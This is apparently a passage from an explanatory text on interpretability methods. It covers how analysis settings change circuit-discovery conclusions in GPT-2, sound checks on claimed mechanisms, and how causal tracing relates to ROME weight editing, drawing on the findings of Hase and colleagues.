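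Settings can change the conclusion as well as the list of connections. Miller and colleagues (2024), cited in Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), found that seemingly minor ablation choices greatly changed faithfulness scores. Mahale varied seven choices together for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, including the search method, ablation, behaviour measurement and data.

Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. Mahale reduced each circuit to a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Pairs of these combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a small one mainly in late layers.

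Much of the disagreement arose because the circuits varied in size, from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only the locations of equal-sized circuits, 27% of pairs still disagreed. Measuring behaviour the same way throughout lowered the original disagreement rate only to 59%, and no other single choice made more difference.

Mahale also disputes that the circuits are interchangeable, because they were right on different prompts. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.015. But a third of the circuits had only ten connections. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, so some circuits did little better than guessing and should not be counted as competing explanations.

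Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the most accurate sizes, so those circuits may well make different mistakes. Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in all but the smallest model, but did not correct for chance agreement. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The experiments that added one band's connections to the shared core are better evidence that the circuits perform the same computation.

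### Checks on a claimed mechanism

One easy check is to repeat the search. In Makou and colleagues' copying experiment, 27–79% of connections, depending on the model, did not appear in all three searches on the same frequency band. They recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that appear in most of them. They also recommend testing each circuit on every condition before claiming that a model uses different mechanisms for two conditions.

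A test of a circuit's faithfulness should preserve only the connections in the circuit, but many studies also keep every other outgoing connection of the selected components. Keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for the core shared by all frequency bands, which could make an incomplete circuit look faithful.

Requiring circuits to reproduce more of the output can also make them more consistent. For one search method, Chen and colleagues found that the lowest overlap between two indirect-object circuits was 6% when the circuits only had to predict the right name and 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution.

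Random components are a weak control. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero while Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. This lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because their activity barely changed between questions. The answer depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular capital.

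Mahale proposes that anyone who submits a circuit to a regulator as evidence should list the settings a competent analyst could defend and report how many of them support the same statement. In the study, the most common statement reached 41% agreement, while even the most lenient standard required 80%.

### From causal tracing to editing

*Causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for the activations that carry a fact. It is a form of activation patching in which random noise takes the place of a counterfactual input:

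1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In one example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
2. Add noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. If it rises to 0.5, the tracing effect is $(0.5 - 0.001)/(0.923 - 0.001)$, or 0.54.

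On average, early to middle MLP layers had large effects at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes the weights of one such layer. It treats the matrix $W$, which converts neuron activations into the MLP's output, as a lookup table. Let $k$ be the neuron activations at the subject's last token. ROME finds an output $v^*$ that would make the model give a new answer, then replaces $W$ with

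$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over many texts. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and another subject's activations are at right angles to $k$, its output does not change. If both vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.1, the other subject receives a tenth of the edit. Overlapping representations can therefore spread an edit to unrelated facts, even if the layer is the right one.

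### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a fact is easier to edit at the layers where causal tracing locates it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already got right. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME could insert a false answer there, such as Sweden for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid.

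At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editing methods usually change, yet edits to the usual layers still worked.

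ROME succeeded so often that there was little variation in editing success for tracing to predict. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried less successful editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, choosing an early to middle layer worked better than following the tracing result.

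The residual stream may explain why an edit can succeed without changing the place where the model stored the original fact. If layers 10 to 15 together add 5 to the logit of "Spain", an edit in layer 6 could leave those layers alone and still succeed by adding 10 to the logit of "Sweden". Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do.

The paper does not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing identifies which activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing depends on which weights can change the answer. Tracing also pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens. The experiments cover short factual prompts in two models, so the link between tracing and editing might be closer for other kinds of behaviour.

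A successful edit is likewise weak evidence that researchers have found the right location. For example, Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd" shows that the weight pieces they identified can control those completions. To show that these pieces are the best place to intervene, researchers would also have to try similar edits elsewhere and compare the edits' success and side effects.
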